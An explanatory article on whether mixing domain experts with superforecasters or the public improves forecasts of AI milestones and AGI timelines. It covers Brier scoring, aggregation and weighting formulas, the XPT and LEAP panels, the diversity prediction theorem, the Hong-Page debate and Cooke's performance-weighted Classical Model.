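# Mixed expert and non-expert forecasting panels for AI timelines and capability milestones

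## What mixed panels are and how their forecasts are scored

A forecasting panel is a group of people who each estimate how likely an event is or when it will happen. An organiser then combines their answers into one forecast. A mixed panel includes both people with professional knowledge of the subject and people without it. Organisers use panels to estimate when AI systems will pass particular tests, how widely people will use them, and when, if ever, they will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Surveys define AGI differently, but the term broadly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

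AI researchers are the obvious people to ask for forecasts about AI, since they know what current systems can do and what the laboratories are trying next. But most have no scored record of putting probabilities on a technology's future, which is a different skill from knowing how it works. Some forecasters have excellent scored records, though they earned them mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a short time.

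Research on other subjects is inconclusive. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes studies in which experts forecast more accurately than novices, probably because they know the domain and can adjust when the data change. It also describes studies in which the forecasts of large crowds of novices, combined by a simple rule, rival the combined forecasts of experts. The review finds no accepted theory of how to merge expert opinions into one forecast, so researchers have to compare methods by their accuracy on past questions, and no such questions exist for AGI.

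### Experts, skilled generalists and the public

A domain expert has professional or research knowledge of the subject of the question. The label depends on the question, so a biosecurity researcher is a domain expert on pandemics but a non-expert on language models.

"Non-expert" covers two very different groups. One is skilled generalists, who have shown that they forecast well but have no special knowledge of the subject. The best known are the superforecasters, who emerged from a tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project recruited thousands of online volunteers, scored them, and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters.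 The volunteers were not representative of the general population, since 83% were men and more than half had postgraduate training. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, has since added top performers from its public forecasting site to the superforecasters.

The other population is the general public, who are not selected for accuracy. On the resolved questions of a 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored far below both superforecasters and domain experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Findings that "non-experts" match experts usually concern people selected for accuracy, so they give no reason to expect the same of the general public.

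### Three comparisons

People who claim that experts are, or are not, the better forecasters may have any of three comparisons in mind:

- One expert against one non-expert. Is a typical AI researcher more accurate than a typical generalist?
- An expert aggregate against a non-expert aggregate. (An aggregate is one forecast computed from many.) Is the median of fifty researchers more accurate than the median of fifty generalists?
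- An expert aggregate against a mixed aggregate. Is the median of the researchers more or less accurate than a figure computed from researchers and generalists together?

Comparing individual forecasters helps someone who can consult only one person, and comparing the expert and non-expert aggregates helps someone who must choose between the two panels. Whether to add non-experts to an expert panel depends only on how the expert aggregate compares with the mixed one. Even that comparison can mislead if the mixed panel is larger. Fifty researchers plus fifty generalists may beat fifty researchers because averaging a hundred forecasts removes more noise than averaging fifty, and another fifty researchers might have done as well or better. A fair test compares panels of the same size, or at least compares adding non-experts with adding as many experts as the same money would buy.

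### Scoring a forecast

Panel members usually state a probability, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will do a specified task by the end of 2027. For quantities, they may give a single best guess or several quantiles. A forecaster whose 25th percentile for a test score is 40% thinks there is a 25% chance that the score will be 40% or lower. Nobody can score these forecasts until the question resolves, which happens when the organiser declares the outcome using a rule stated in advance.

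The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (The original version of the score, which the Good Judgment Project used, adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so its values are twice as large on such questions.)

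Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone really believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. Her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast she reports, and the first is zero only when she reports her actual belief. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". If a panel organiser ties payment to a proper rule, members have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

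A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, events to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. She may still know very little. If a fifth of the milestones on a list arrive on schedule, a panellist who answers 20% for every milestone is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the milestones that arrive on schedule from those that don't. Her average Brier score is 0.16, while a forecaster who gave 100% to the milestones that arrived on schedule and 0% to the rest would score 0. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to discriminate, so comparisons between groups mostly rely on it or on closely related scores.

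The table below applies the score to two questions, using invented numbers. The event in question A happens and the event in question B does not. Either of two non-expert groups, X and Y, could join the same experts, and each mixed forecast is the plain average of the experts' aggregate and that group's aggregate.

| Forecast | Question A (happens) | Question B (does not) | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
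| Experts | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Non-expert group X | 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Experts and X | 65% | 40% | 0.141 |
| Non-expert group Y | 70% | 70% | 0.290 |
| Experts and Y | 80% | 65% | 0.231 |

Both non-expert groups are less accurate than the experts, but adding X improves the experts' forecast and adding Y damages it. X is too low on A but sensible on B, where the experts were badly wrong, while Y repeats the experts' mistake on B and makes it worse. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note more generally that combining methods is more useful when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated. Ranking experts and non-experts by accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether mixing them will help.

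### Combining many forecasts into one

The simplest aggregate is the mean. Francis Galton showed in 1907 that it could be more accurate than the individual guesses it combines. The median, which is the middle value when the forecasts are ranked, is less sensitive to outliers. If five panellists say 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%. The mean is better if the panellist who said 80% knows something the others don't, but the median is better if she misread the question. Most AI panels report medians.

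For a mixed panel there is also the matter of weights. If *E* is the expert aggregate and *N* the non-expert one, a weighted average takes the form

*wE* + (1 − *w*)*N*

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the experts' share of the say. Pooling everybody and taking one mean or median fixes the shares by headcount, often without anyone having decided that they should be so. A panel with 300 experts and 1,400 members of the public would then produce something close to a public forecast. Two mixed aggregates built from the same answers can differ a good deal, and a result for one choice of weights need not hold for another.

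Organisers sometimes also extremise, which means pushing the combined probability towards 0 or 1. One common formula is

*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

with *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 84%, and 30% becomes about 16%. The reasoning is that each panellist holds only part of the available evidence and is cautious for that reason. If they could pool what they know they would be more confident, but averaging their probabilities preserves the caution of each. There is a related mathematical result, which McAndrew and colleagues summarise: a weighted average of well-calibrated probability distributions is itself too spread out, and so miscalibrated. The Good Judgment Project extremised its official forecasts.

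The adjustment depends on panellists holding different evidence. If they have all read the same articles, their agreement adds little evidence, and extremising only exaggerates any error they share. In the 70% example, extremising improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not.

### The two main AI panels

Much of the evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods.

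FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, in a summary co-written with FRI, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the breakdown of experts by field adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Fewer than half of the experts were therefore domain experts on AI questions. FRI recruited the experts by approaching organisations, university departments and company laboratories and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Independent analysts then screened the applicants for expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.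 The experts may therefore not be representative of AI researchers at large.

The tournament had 172 questions, some due to resolve within a few years and others reaching to 2100. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, so researchers can compare their independent forecasts with those they made after discussion. They then worked in teams, and each team wrote a summary with the best case for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments with each other only after an earlier round of teamwork. Discussion lasted four months, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. FRI paid for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Alongside the tournament,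 FRI put a subset of the questions to college graduates, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, who did not take part in the discussions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a survey rather than a tournament. FRI started it in June 2025 and plans to send out new questions every month for at least three years. Members answer on their own, without team discussion. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three rounds:

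- 76 computer scientists, whom FRI sought among highly cited authors and the authors of top-rated papers at leading machine-learning conferences
- 76 people in the AI industry, whom it sought among contributors to frontier models and employees of heavily funded AI companies
- 68 economists, from highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists and the attendance lists of conferences on the economics of AI
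- 119 policy specialists, mainly research staff at think tanks and institutes that work on AI

FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others. About 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of all invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of all invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for such differences, but this can only correct for measured traits.

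LEAP's 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc. Its 1,400 members of the public were largely people who had stuck with earlier multi-week FRI projects on an online research platform. FRI added older Republicans and people without a college degree, who were scarce in the first batch, and weighted the sample to match the US population. The weighted sample resembles the country in age, income and politics, but its members have more practice and probably more patience than the average American.

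The groups differ in effort as well as knowledge. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each LEAP survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 a survey, with additional prizes for accuracy. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate than experts on LEAP questions, some of the difference may come from the extra time they spent.

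LEAP leads with the experts' median and reports the other groups' figures beside it. This is useful for comparing groups, but it is not a mixed forecast in the sense used here. To produce one, someone has to choose weights and compute it from the answers.

### Milestones and timelines

Both panels include two kinds of question that need different treatment. Some are about capability milestones, which are AI achievements that an outsider can check. XPT participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, and LEAP members forecast the highest score that any model will reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Organisers can judge these forecasts within a few years against a medal standard or a published score.

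Other questions ask for a timeline, the date by which AI will reach some broad level of ability such as AGI. The outcome may be decades away, and people may not agree that it has arrived when it does. Question writers can avoid this problem by naming a judge. For example, one XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This makes the question resolvable, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress.

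The long wait for outcomes is a harder problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and forecasts of AGI dates have both problems. A panellist who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 may have to wait until then for a Brier score, and one resolved question would still be little evidence of her skill. Nearly all the scored evidence about mixed panels therefore comes from milestones and other short-range questions.

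## The case for adding non-experts: errors that cancel

If every researcher on a panel predicts a milestone two years too early, their mean forecast is also two years too early. Advocates of mixed panels argue that experts in a field tend to err in the same direction, so less accurate outsiders can still improve the panel's forecast, as group X did in the invented example above.

### Why experts might err together

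The journalist James Surowiecki popularised the wider idea in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). Discover's *knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* recounts the usual examples, in which people guess without influencing each other. Surowiecki thought that crowds are wise under conditions of that kind. An organiser can easily arrange this, and LEAP members, for instance, answer alone. But people who have never met may still have learned the same things from the same sources, and then their errors will be similar.

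Scott Page (2007) argues in *Making the Difference* that people who trained together tend to make the same errors. People predict by sorting the world into categories and attaching an expectation to each, and those who trained together tend to use the same categories. Page argues that an outside consultant can help a company while knowing less about its business than its managers do, as long as she is moderately capable and thinks differently. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll similarly argues that averaging works best when some guesses are too high and others too low, which is more likely when people have different information and different training.

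AI researchers may make similar errors because they read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, and many work for companies that gain when investors expect rapid progress. A generalist forecaster may know much less about how engineers train models but more about how often confident predictions of new technology have failed. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) credits Hogarth with showing in 1978 that the accuracy of an average depends on both the judges' expertise and the independence of their errors, so a less expert panel can beat a more expert one whose members tend to make the same errors.

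Page thinks outsiders need some relevant knowledge to be useful. He gives the example of a car company asking its engineers which types of car will sell. The engineers would be good at predicting which of two designs will last longer, but they know little about consumers, so the company "may as well ask them to predict the Oscars". His main academic example of useful outsiders is the visiting committee that reviews a university department, whose members come from the same discipline or a neighbouring one. This example supports adding economists to a panel of computer scientists more directly than adding the general public.

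Some evidence suggests that experts err together, at least in economics. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly asks professional economists to forecast US economic indicators without seeing each other's answers. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, compared 15,455 sets of these forecasts, with an average of 35 forecasters per set, with what happened. If the forecasters' errors were unbiased and independent, the mean of 35 forecasts would have about a sixth of one forecaster's typical error. A random forecaster was off by about 22% on average, and the mean forecast by about 20%. A few very large errors inflate both figures, so the comparison is rough, but averaging clearly removed very little of the error.

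Outsiders would not necessarily have helped. Some of the economists' shared error must come from shocks that nobody foresaw, and a panel of nurses would have missed those too. Outsiders can offset only the errors that people make because they are economists.

### The diversity identity

The basic mathematics is short. Let *x* stand for each panellist's forecast, *m* for the mean of the forecasts and *t* for the truth. Then

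(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. To prove it, split each person's error into her distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the panel eliminates the cross term, because deviations from the mean sum to zero. Page calls the result the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

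Suppose a milestone will arrive in 10 years, and three experts predict 6, 7 and 8 years. The table shows what happens when an organiser adds two non-experts who predict 14 and 5 years, or two who predict 3 and 4.

| Panel | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (6, 7, 8) | 7 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Experts plus 14 and 5 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
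| Experts plus 3 and 4 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 3.44 | 19.36 |

The non-experts at 14 and 5 have squared errors of 16 and 25, so each is worse than the average expert, yet adding them cuts the panel's squared error by more than half. Adding two more experts at 7 would have left it at 9. The improvement comes entirely from the forecast of 14, the only one above the true value. The non-experts at 3 and 4 underestimate by even more than the experts do, so adding them more than doubles the panel's squared error.

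The identity applies to the mean, but most AI panels report medians. With the helpful pair added, the forecasts are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 14, and their median is still 7, so a panel that reported its median would gain nothing from that pair. The harmful pair would lower the median to 6 and raise its squared error from 9 to 16. A few outsiders who disagree strongly with the experts can correct a mean, but they can move a median only to the next forecast in order.

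Page illustrates the identity with seven published predictions of the 2005 draft in American football, in which professional teams take turns picking new players. He adds up each forecaster's squared errors over the first dozen or so picks. The best forecaster scored 75 and the worst 235, and the average score was 137.3. The variance of the predictions was 102.9, so the mean prediction scored 34.4, better than any of the seven. Page concludes that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability".

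That goes too far because, as Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, the two terms depend on the same forecasts, so an organiser cannot raise the variance and leave the individual errors unchanged. In his example, two forecasters move further apart, their variance rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the squared error of their mean rises from 0.0025 to about 0.106. In the table above, the second and third panels both have a higher variance than the experts alone, but only one has a smaller error. Recruiting more accurate people also lowers the worst possible result, because the squared error of the mean can never exceed the average individual squared error. Recruiting people who merely disagree gives no such guarantee.

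Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that when economists in the Philadelphia survey disagreed more about US national income, their mean forecast tended to be worse. The data ran from 1968 to 2019. The pattern probably arises because hard questions cause both disagreement and error, and we can learn little from it about the effect of adding different people to the panel for a given question. But it does mean that a wide spread of forecasts is not a sign that the average is reliable.

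### When a mixed average beats the experts alone

An organiser can use two numbers to work out whether to combine an expert aggregate with a non-expert one. The first, *k*, is the non-expert aggregate's root-mean-square error divided by the expert aggregate's. The second, *r*, measures how much the two aggregates err in the same direction. It is the average product of their errors divided by the product of their root-mean-square errors. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, *r* includes constant biases, so it is 1 if both groups are always five years too early.

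Set the experts' mean squared error to 1. The non-experts' is then *k*², and a 50/50 average of the two aggregates has a mean squared error of

(1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) / 4

This is below 1, and the mixed forecast beats the experts, when

*k*² + 2*rk* < 3

or equivalently when *k* < √(*r*² + 3) − *r*. If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the non-experts' typical error can be up to 1.73 times the experts'. At *r* = 0.5 the limit is about 1.30, and at *r* = 0.9 it is about 1.05. If *r* is 1, the non-experts have to be more accurate than the experts for the mixture to help at all.

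Because the Brier score is a squared error, the same condition works for probabilities, with *k* as the square root of the ratio of the mean Brier scores. A limit of 1.30 on *k* allows the non-experts' score to be about 70% worse than the experts', while a limit of 1.05 allows only about 11%. In the previous section's invented two-question example, group X had *k* ≈ 1.04 and *r* ≈ 0.47, well within the limit. Group Y had *k* ≈ 1.25 and *r* ≈ 0.97, which put it above its limit of about 1.01.

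A surprise that affects everyone equally does not change whether mixing helps. Suppose each group's error is the sum of a shared shock and a part specific to that group, and the shock is unrelated to either group's specific part. The shock raises *r* but also pulls *k* towards 1, and it cancels out of the condition for the mixture to do better. The proportional gain is smaller, though, because most of the error now comes from the shock, which mixing cannot reduce. This is one reason to expect only modest gains from mixed panels on very uncertain events, even where they improve the forecasts.

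### Choosing the weights

Nobody has to give the two groups equal shares. The share for the non-experts that minimises the mean squared error is

(1 − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

The denominator is positive in every case of interest, so the non-experts get a positive weight only if *rk* < 1, that is, if *r* is below 1/*k*. For non-experts with a typical error 1.5 times the experts', *r* has to be below 0.67. Above that level, their error is mostly an exaggerated version of the experts' error. The formula then gives them a negative weight, which puts the best combined forecast further from theirs than the experts' forecast is.

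The next table gives examples. Errors are relative to the experts' mean squared error, so a value below 1 is an improvement. Negative shares appear as zero.

| *k* | *r* | Error of a 50/50 average | Best non-expert share | Error with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 32% | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0% | 1.00 |
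| 1.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 14% | 0.96 |

At *k* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.5, the non-experts should still get a small weight. Giving them 14% would make the forecast about 4% better than the experts' alone, but giving them half would make it 19% worse, so an organiser who overestimates their proper share risks losing far more accuracy than she could gain.

She will also find the best non-expert share hard to estimate. Suppose she has ten resolved questions, the correlation between the two groups' errors on them is 0.5, and she knows that *k* is exactly 1.2. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the best share could be anywhere from 42% to zero. With forty questions, the interval narrows to between 0.22 and 0.70, and the share to between 38% and 21%. In practice she also has to estimate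 *k*. And forty AI questions may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones, because a single year of rapid progress can settle many of them in the same direction.

According to *Getting more wisdom from the crowd*, the best way to combine judgments depends on how much the decision maker knows about each judge's ability and about the dependencies between judges. When she knows little, a simple average is a reasonable choice. It has performed robustly in many situations, and researchers who know little about their judges usually use it.

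Equal weights are also optimal when every pair of forecasters has equally correlated errors, according to a result by Engle and Kelly cited in *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025). (The forecasters must also be equally accurate.) If the argument for mixing is right, two experts should have more similar errors than an expert and an outsider, so a mixed panel does not meet the equal-correlation condition. An organiser who does not know the correlations can prudently weight everyone equally, but she cannot claim that the weights are optimal.

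### Panel size and composition

The value of a different point of view rises with the size of the panel. If the members of one group are equally accurate and each pair has errors with correlation *ρ*, the mean squared error of an average of *n* of them is

individual mean squared error × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows, but the first term, the shared error, remains. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that simple averages of professional forecasters improve with sharply diminishing gains as more forecasters are added, as expected from the formula.

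In a hypothetical example, each expert has a mean squared error of 100 and each non-expert has 200, but the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the non-experts' only 0.2. One expert is much more accurate than one non-expert. Averaging six forecasts from either group gives the same mean squared error, about 67. With a hundred forecasts from each, the experts' average has an error of about 60 and the non-experts' about 42. I chose the numbers to make the crossover visible, and real non-experts may not err so independently. People who get their ideas about AI from the same headlines and films could easily have more correlated errors than specialists do.

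*Optimal Forecasting Groups* models a panel made up of different types of forecasters. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more with each other than with the errors of other types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in small groups, but in large groups the type whose members' errors covary least with each other should dominate, even if another type is more accurate. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, extend the analysis to forecasters who may be biased. They find that in large groups, making up for a given loss of accuracy always requires the same amount of extra diversity.

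The main AI panels are large by this standard. LEAP, for example, has hundreds of experts, so (1 − *ρ*)/*n* is already tiny and adding another expert of the same kind removes almost no error. Adding people with unusual patterns of errors could help more, if they are not too inaccurate and the organiser recruits enough of them to affect the aggregate.

In an earlier paper, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) ask instead when a crowd is better than one of its members. They measure a crowd's wisdom by the expected difference between an individual's error and the aggregate's error. The simple average always does at least as well in expected squared error as a member picked uniformly at random, however biased or correlated the judgments are. This follows from the diversity identity, because a variance cannot be negative.

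The guarantee no longer holds if one is more likely to pick a skilled individual. In the panel of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 above, the simple average has a squared error of 19.36, while picking one of the three experts at random gives an expected squared error of only 9.67. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that even then, some aggregation rule fixed in advance beats the individual. One such rule weights each person by the probability of picking them. In the example, each expert gets a weight of one third and the non-experts get zero, for a squared error of 9. The theorem therefore supports averaging in general but does not guarantee that a mixed average beats an expert-only one.

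A crowd benefits more from errors that offset each other than from the independent errors people often recommend. The condition for a 50/50 average allows a *k* of up to 1.73 when errors are unrelated and up to 2.30 when *r* is −0.5. It is not obvious where an organiser would find people whose errors reliably run opposite to those of AI researchers, and picking known contrarians would not lower their *k*.

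### Diversity and ability in problem-solving

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page found that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers. This claim is bolder than the results above and has attracted more attention. People sometimes cite it to support opening expert panels to everyone.

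A "problem solver" in their theorem is a procedure that takes a candidate solution and returns one that is at least as good. Solvers on a team take turns, each starting from the previous one's result, until none can improve it. Romaniega gives an example with four candidate solutions, *a* to *d*, in rising order of quality. One solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. The other can only improve *b* to *c*. The first is better on average, but if it starts at *a* it gets stuck at *b*, and adding a second copy of it doesn't help. The two different solvers together always reach *d*.

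Page lists four conditions under which a random team almost always beats a team of the best:

- The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution.
- Everyone in the pool has some competence at the problem.
- For every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement.
- The pool is large, and the teams have more than a handful of members.

Hong and Page ran a simulation in which simple algorithms searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each algorithm had its own ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, so there were 6,840 possible algorithms. Ten algorithms chosen at random and working together did better than the ten that performed best alone. Page's explanation is that the best performers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

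The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She gives a counterexample in which two solutions are equally good, so the theorem needs an added assumption that rules out ties. Her larger objection is that the theorem compares a random team with copies of the best solver. If there are six distinct solvers, a team chosen by fifty rolls of a die will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random team wins because it contains the best solver and all the others. An employer with six applicants can't hire fifty copies of the best one, so in Thompson's view the theorem has no application to real teams.

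She also objects that the theorem does not cover the simulation, because the simulation's algorithms may all get stuck at the same point. When she reran the simulation, teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's diversity measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concludes that randomness, rather than diversity, explains the result.

There is a good reply to her last argument. The measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A team can therefore get a top score with few different steps. Thompson prints the ten best algorithms from one of her runs and a sample random team. The best ten use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while the random ten use 19. This variety in step sizes is more relevant, and it may well explain why the random team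 wins.

This does not establish the general claim that diversity beats ability. The simulation gives neighbouring points unrelated values, so an algorithm that does well on one such landscape may have been lucky, and on smoother landscapes teams of the best performers can do better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Romaniega, who thinks that published replies to Thompson have focused too much on the simulation, proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. His theorem assumes that one member of the diverse team sometimes makes a solution worse, and that the team stops when its members keep reversing each other's changes. His result depends on its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does, which is a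 good reason not to treat either as a fact about teams in general.

Even a flawless version of Hong and Page's argument would not show that non-experts improve forecasts, because it assumes that everyone can tell a better solution from a worse one. Under that assumption, a weak member does the team no harm, since the others carry on from where they were if she has no improvement to offer. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Seyed Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) studies two common ways for groups to solve problems. In one, people work in sequence and build on each other's solutions. In the other, they work separately and the group then takes the best solution anyone found, which requires knowing which one is best. A forecasting panel learns which forecasts were best only when the question resolves, so until then it has to average the bad ones with the good ones.

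Thompson's objections do not affect the diversity identity, and some research suggests that the case for diversity is stronger in forecasting than in problem-solving. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier studies in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on hard technical problems. However, *The more the merrier?* finds that larger groups may do worse on complex problems when it is difficult to demonstrate that an answer is right. That study used strategic puzzles rather than forecasts, but it is also hard to demonstrate that an AGI forecast is right.

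Panels that discuss their forecasts are somewhat closer to Hong and Page's setting. An outsider may point out a consideration the experts missed, and they can adopt it without giving any weight to her forecast. But they have to judge whether it is a good point, and the training that caused their shared error may also lead them to dismiss it.

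## The case for choosing members by expertise or track record

An organiser can find out who is accurate and listen mainly to them, rather than recruiting people who think differently from the experts. People who favour this approach disagree about whom to test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, starts with domain experts and gives the most weight to those who do best on a test in their own field. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by accuracy, regardless of their credentials.

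### Weighting experts by their test results

Cooke developed his method, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), she would have been asking about past changes in food prices.
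2. For each calibration question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
3. The analyst uses the calibration questions to score each expert's statistical accuracy and informativeness.
4. She combines the experts' probability distributions on the questions of interest, weighting each expert by the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

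An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is right about her own uncertainty, then on 20 questions the true value should fall in the two outer ranges about once each and in the two middle ranges about nine times each. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray from this pattern at least as far as she did. To calculate it for *N* questions, the analyst takes the share *s* of true values in each range and the probability *p* that the range should have, and computes

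2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

She then looks up the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the result.

Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over the plausible range. Without this measure, an expert could get a perfect score by giving intervals too wide to be useful.

The next table shows three invented experts who have answered 20 calibration questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

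| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 70% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |
| C | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 30% |

B gives the narrowest intervals, but eight of the 20 true values fall outside her 90% intervals. Even without the cut-off, she would get a weight of only about 1%, because statistical accuracy varies by factors of a hundred while informativeness varies far less. Many real experts resemble B. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level.

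### How well the weights work

In early tests, Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that those tests measured success with Cooke's own score, and that they used the same questions that had set the weights. Cooke and colleagues have since answered the second objection. They set the weights on about 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this across the different possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high. The advantage came from narrower distributions, not from statistical accuracy, which was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43 on average, against 0.54).

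The measure of success is still Cooke's own, and his method looks less impressive when forecasts are judged by their distance from the truth. Cooke and colleagues use the average of the experts' medians as a baseline. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of a forecast that combined the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions, and the performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. This comparison also used the same questions that had set the weights.

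The weights can be unstable, too. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different selections of 13 questions, seven experts received no weight with some selections and all the weight with others.

Even so, the differences between experts seem to be mostly real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times to see how much the experts would differ by luck alone. By luck, about two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average statistical accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

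In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) uses similar data to argue against relying on crowds. In 40 panels with 698 experts, averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking an expert at random, and larger panels tended to have larger errors. He advises people who want better forecasts to "look for better experts not bigger crowds".

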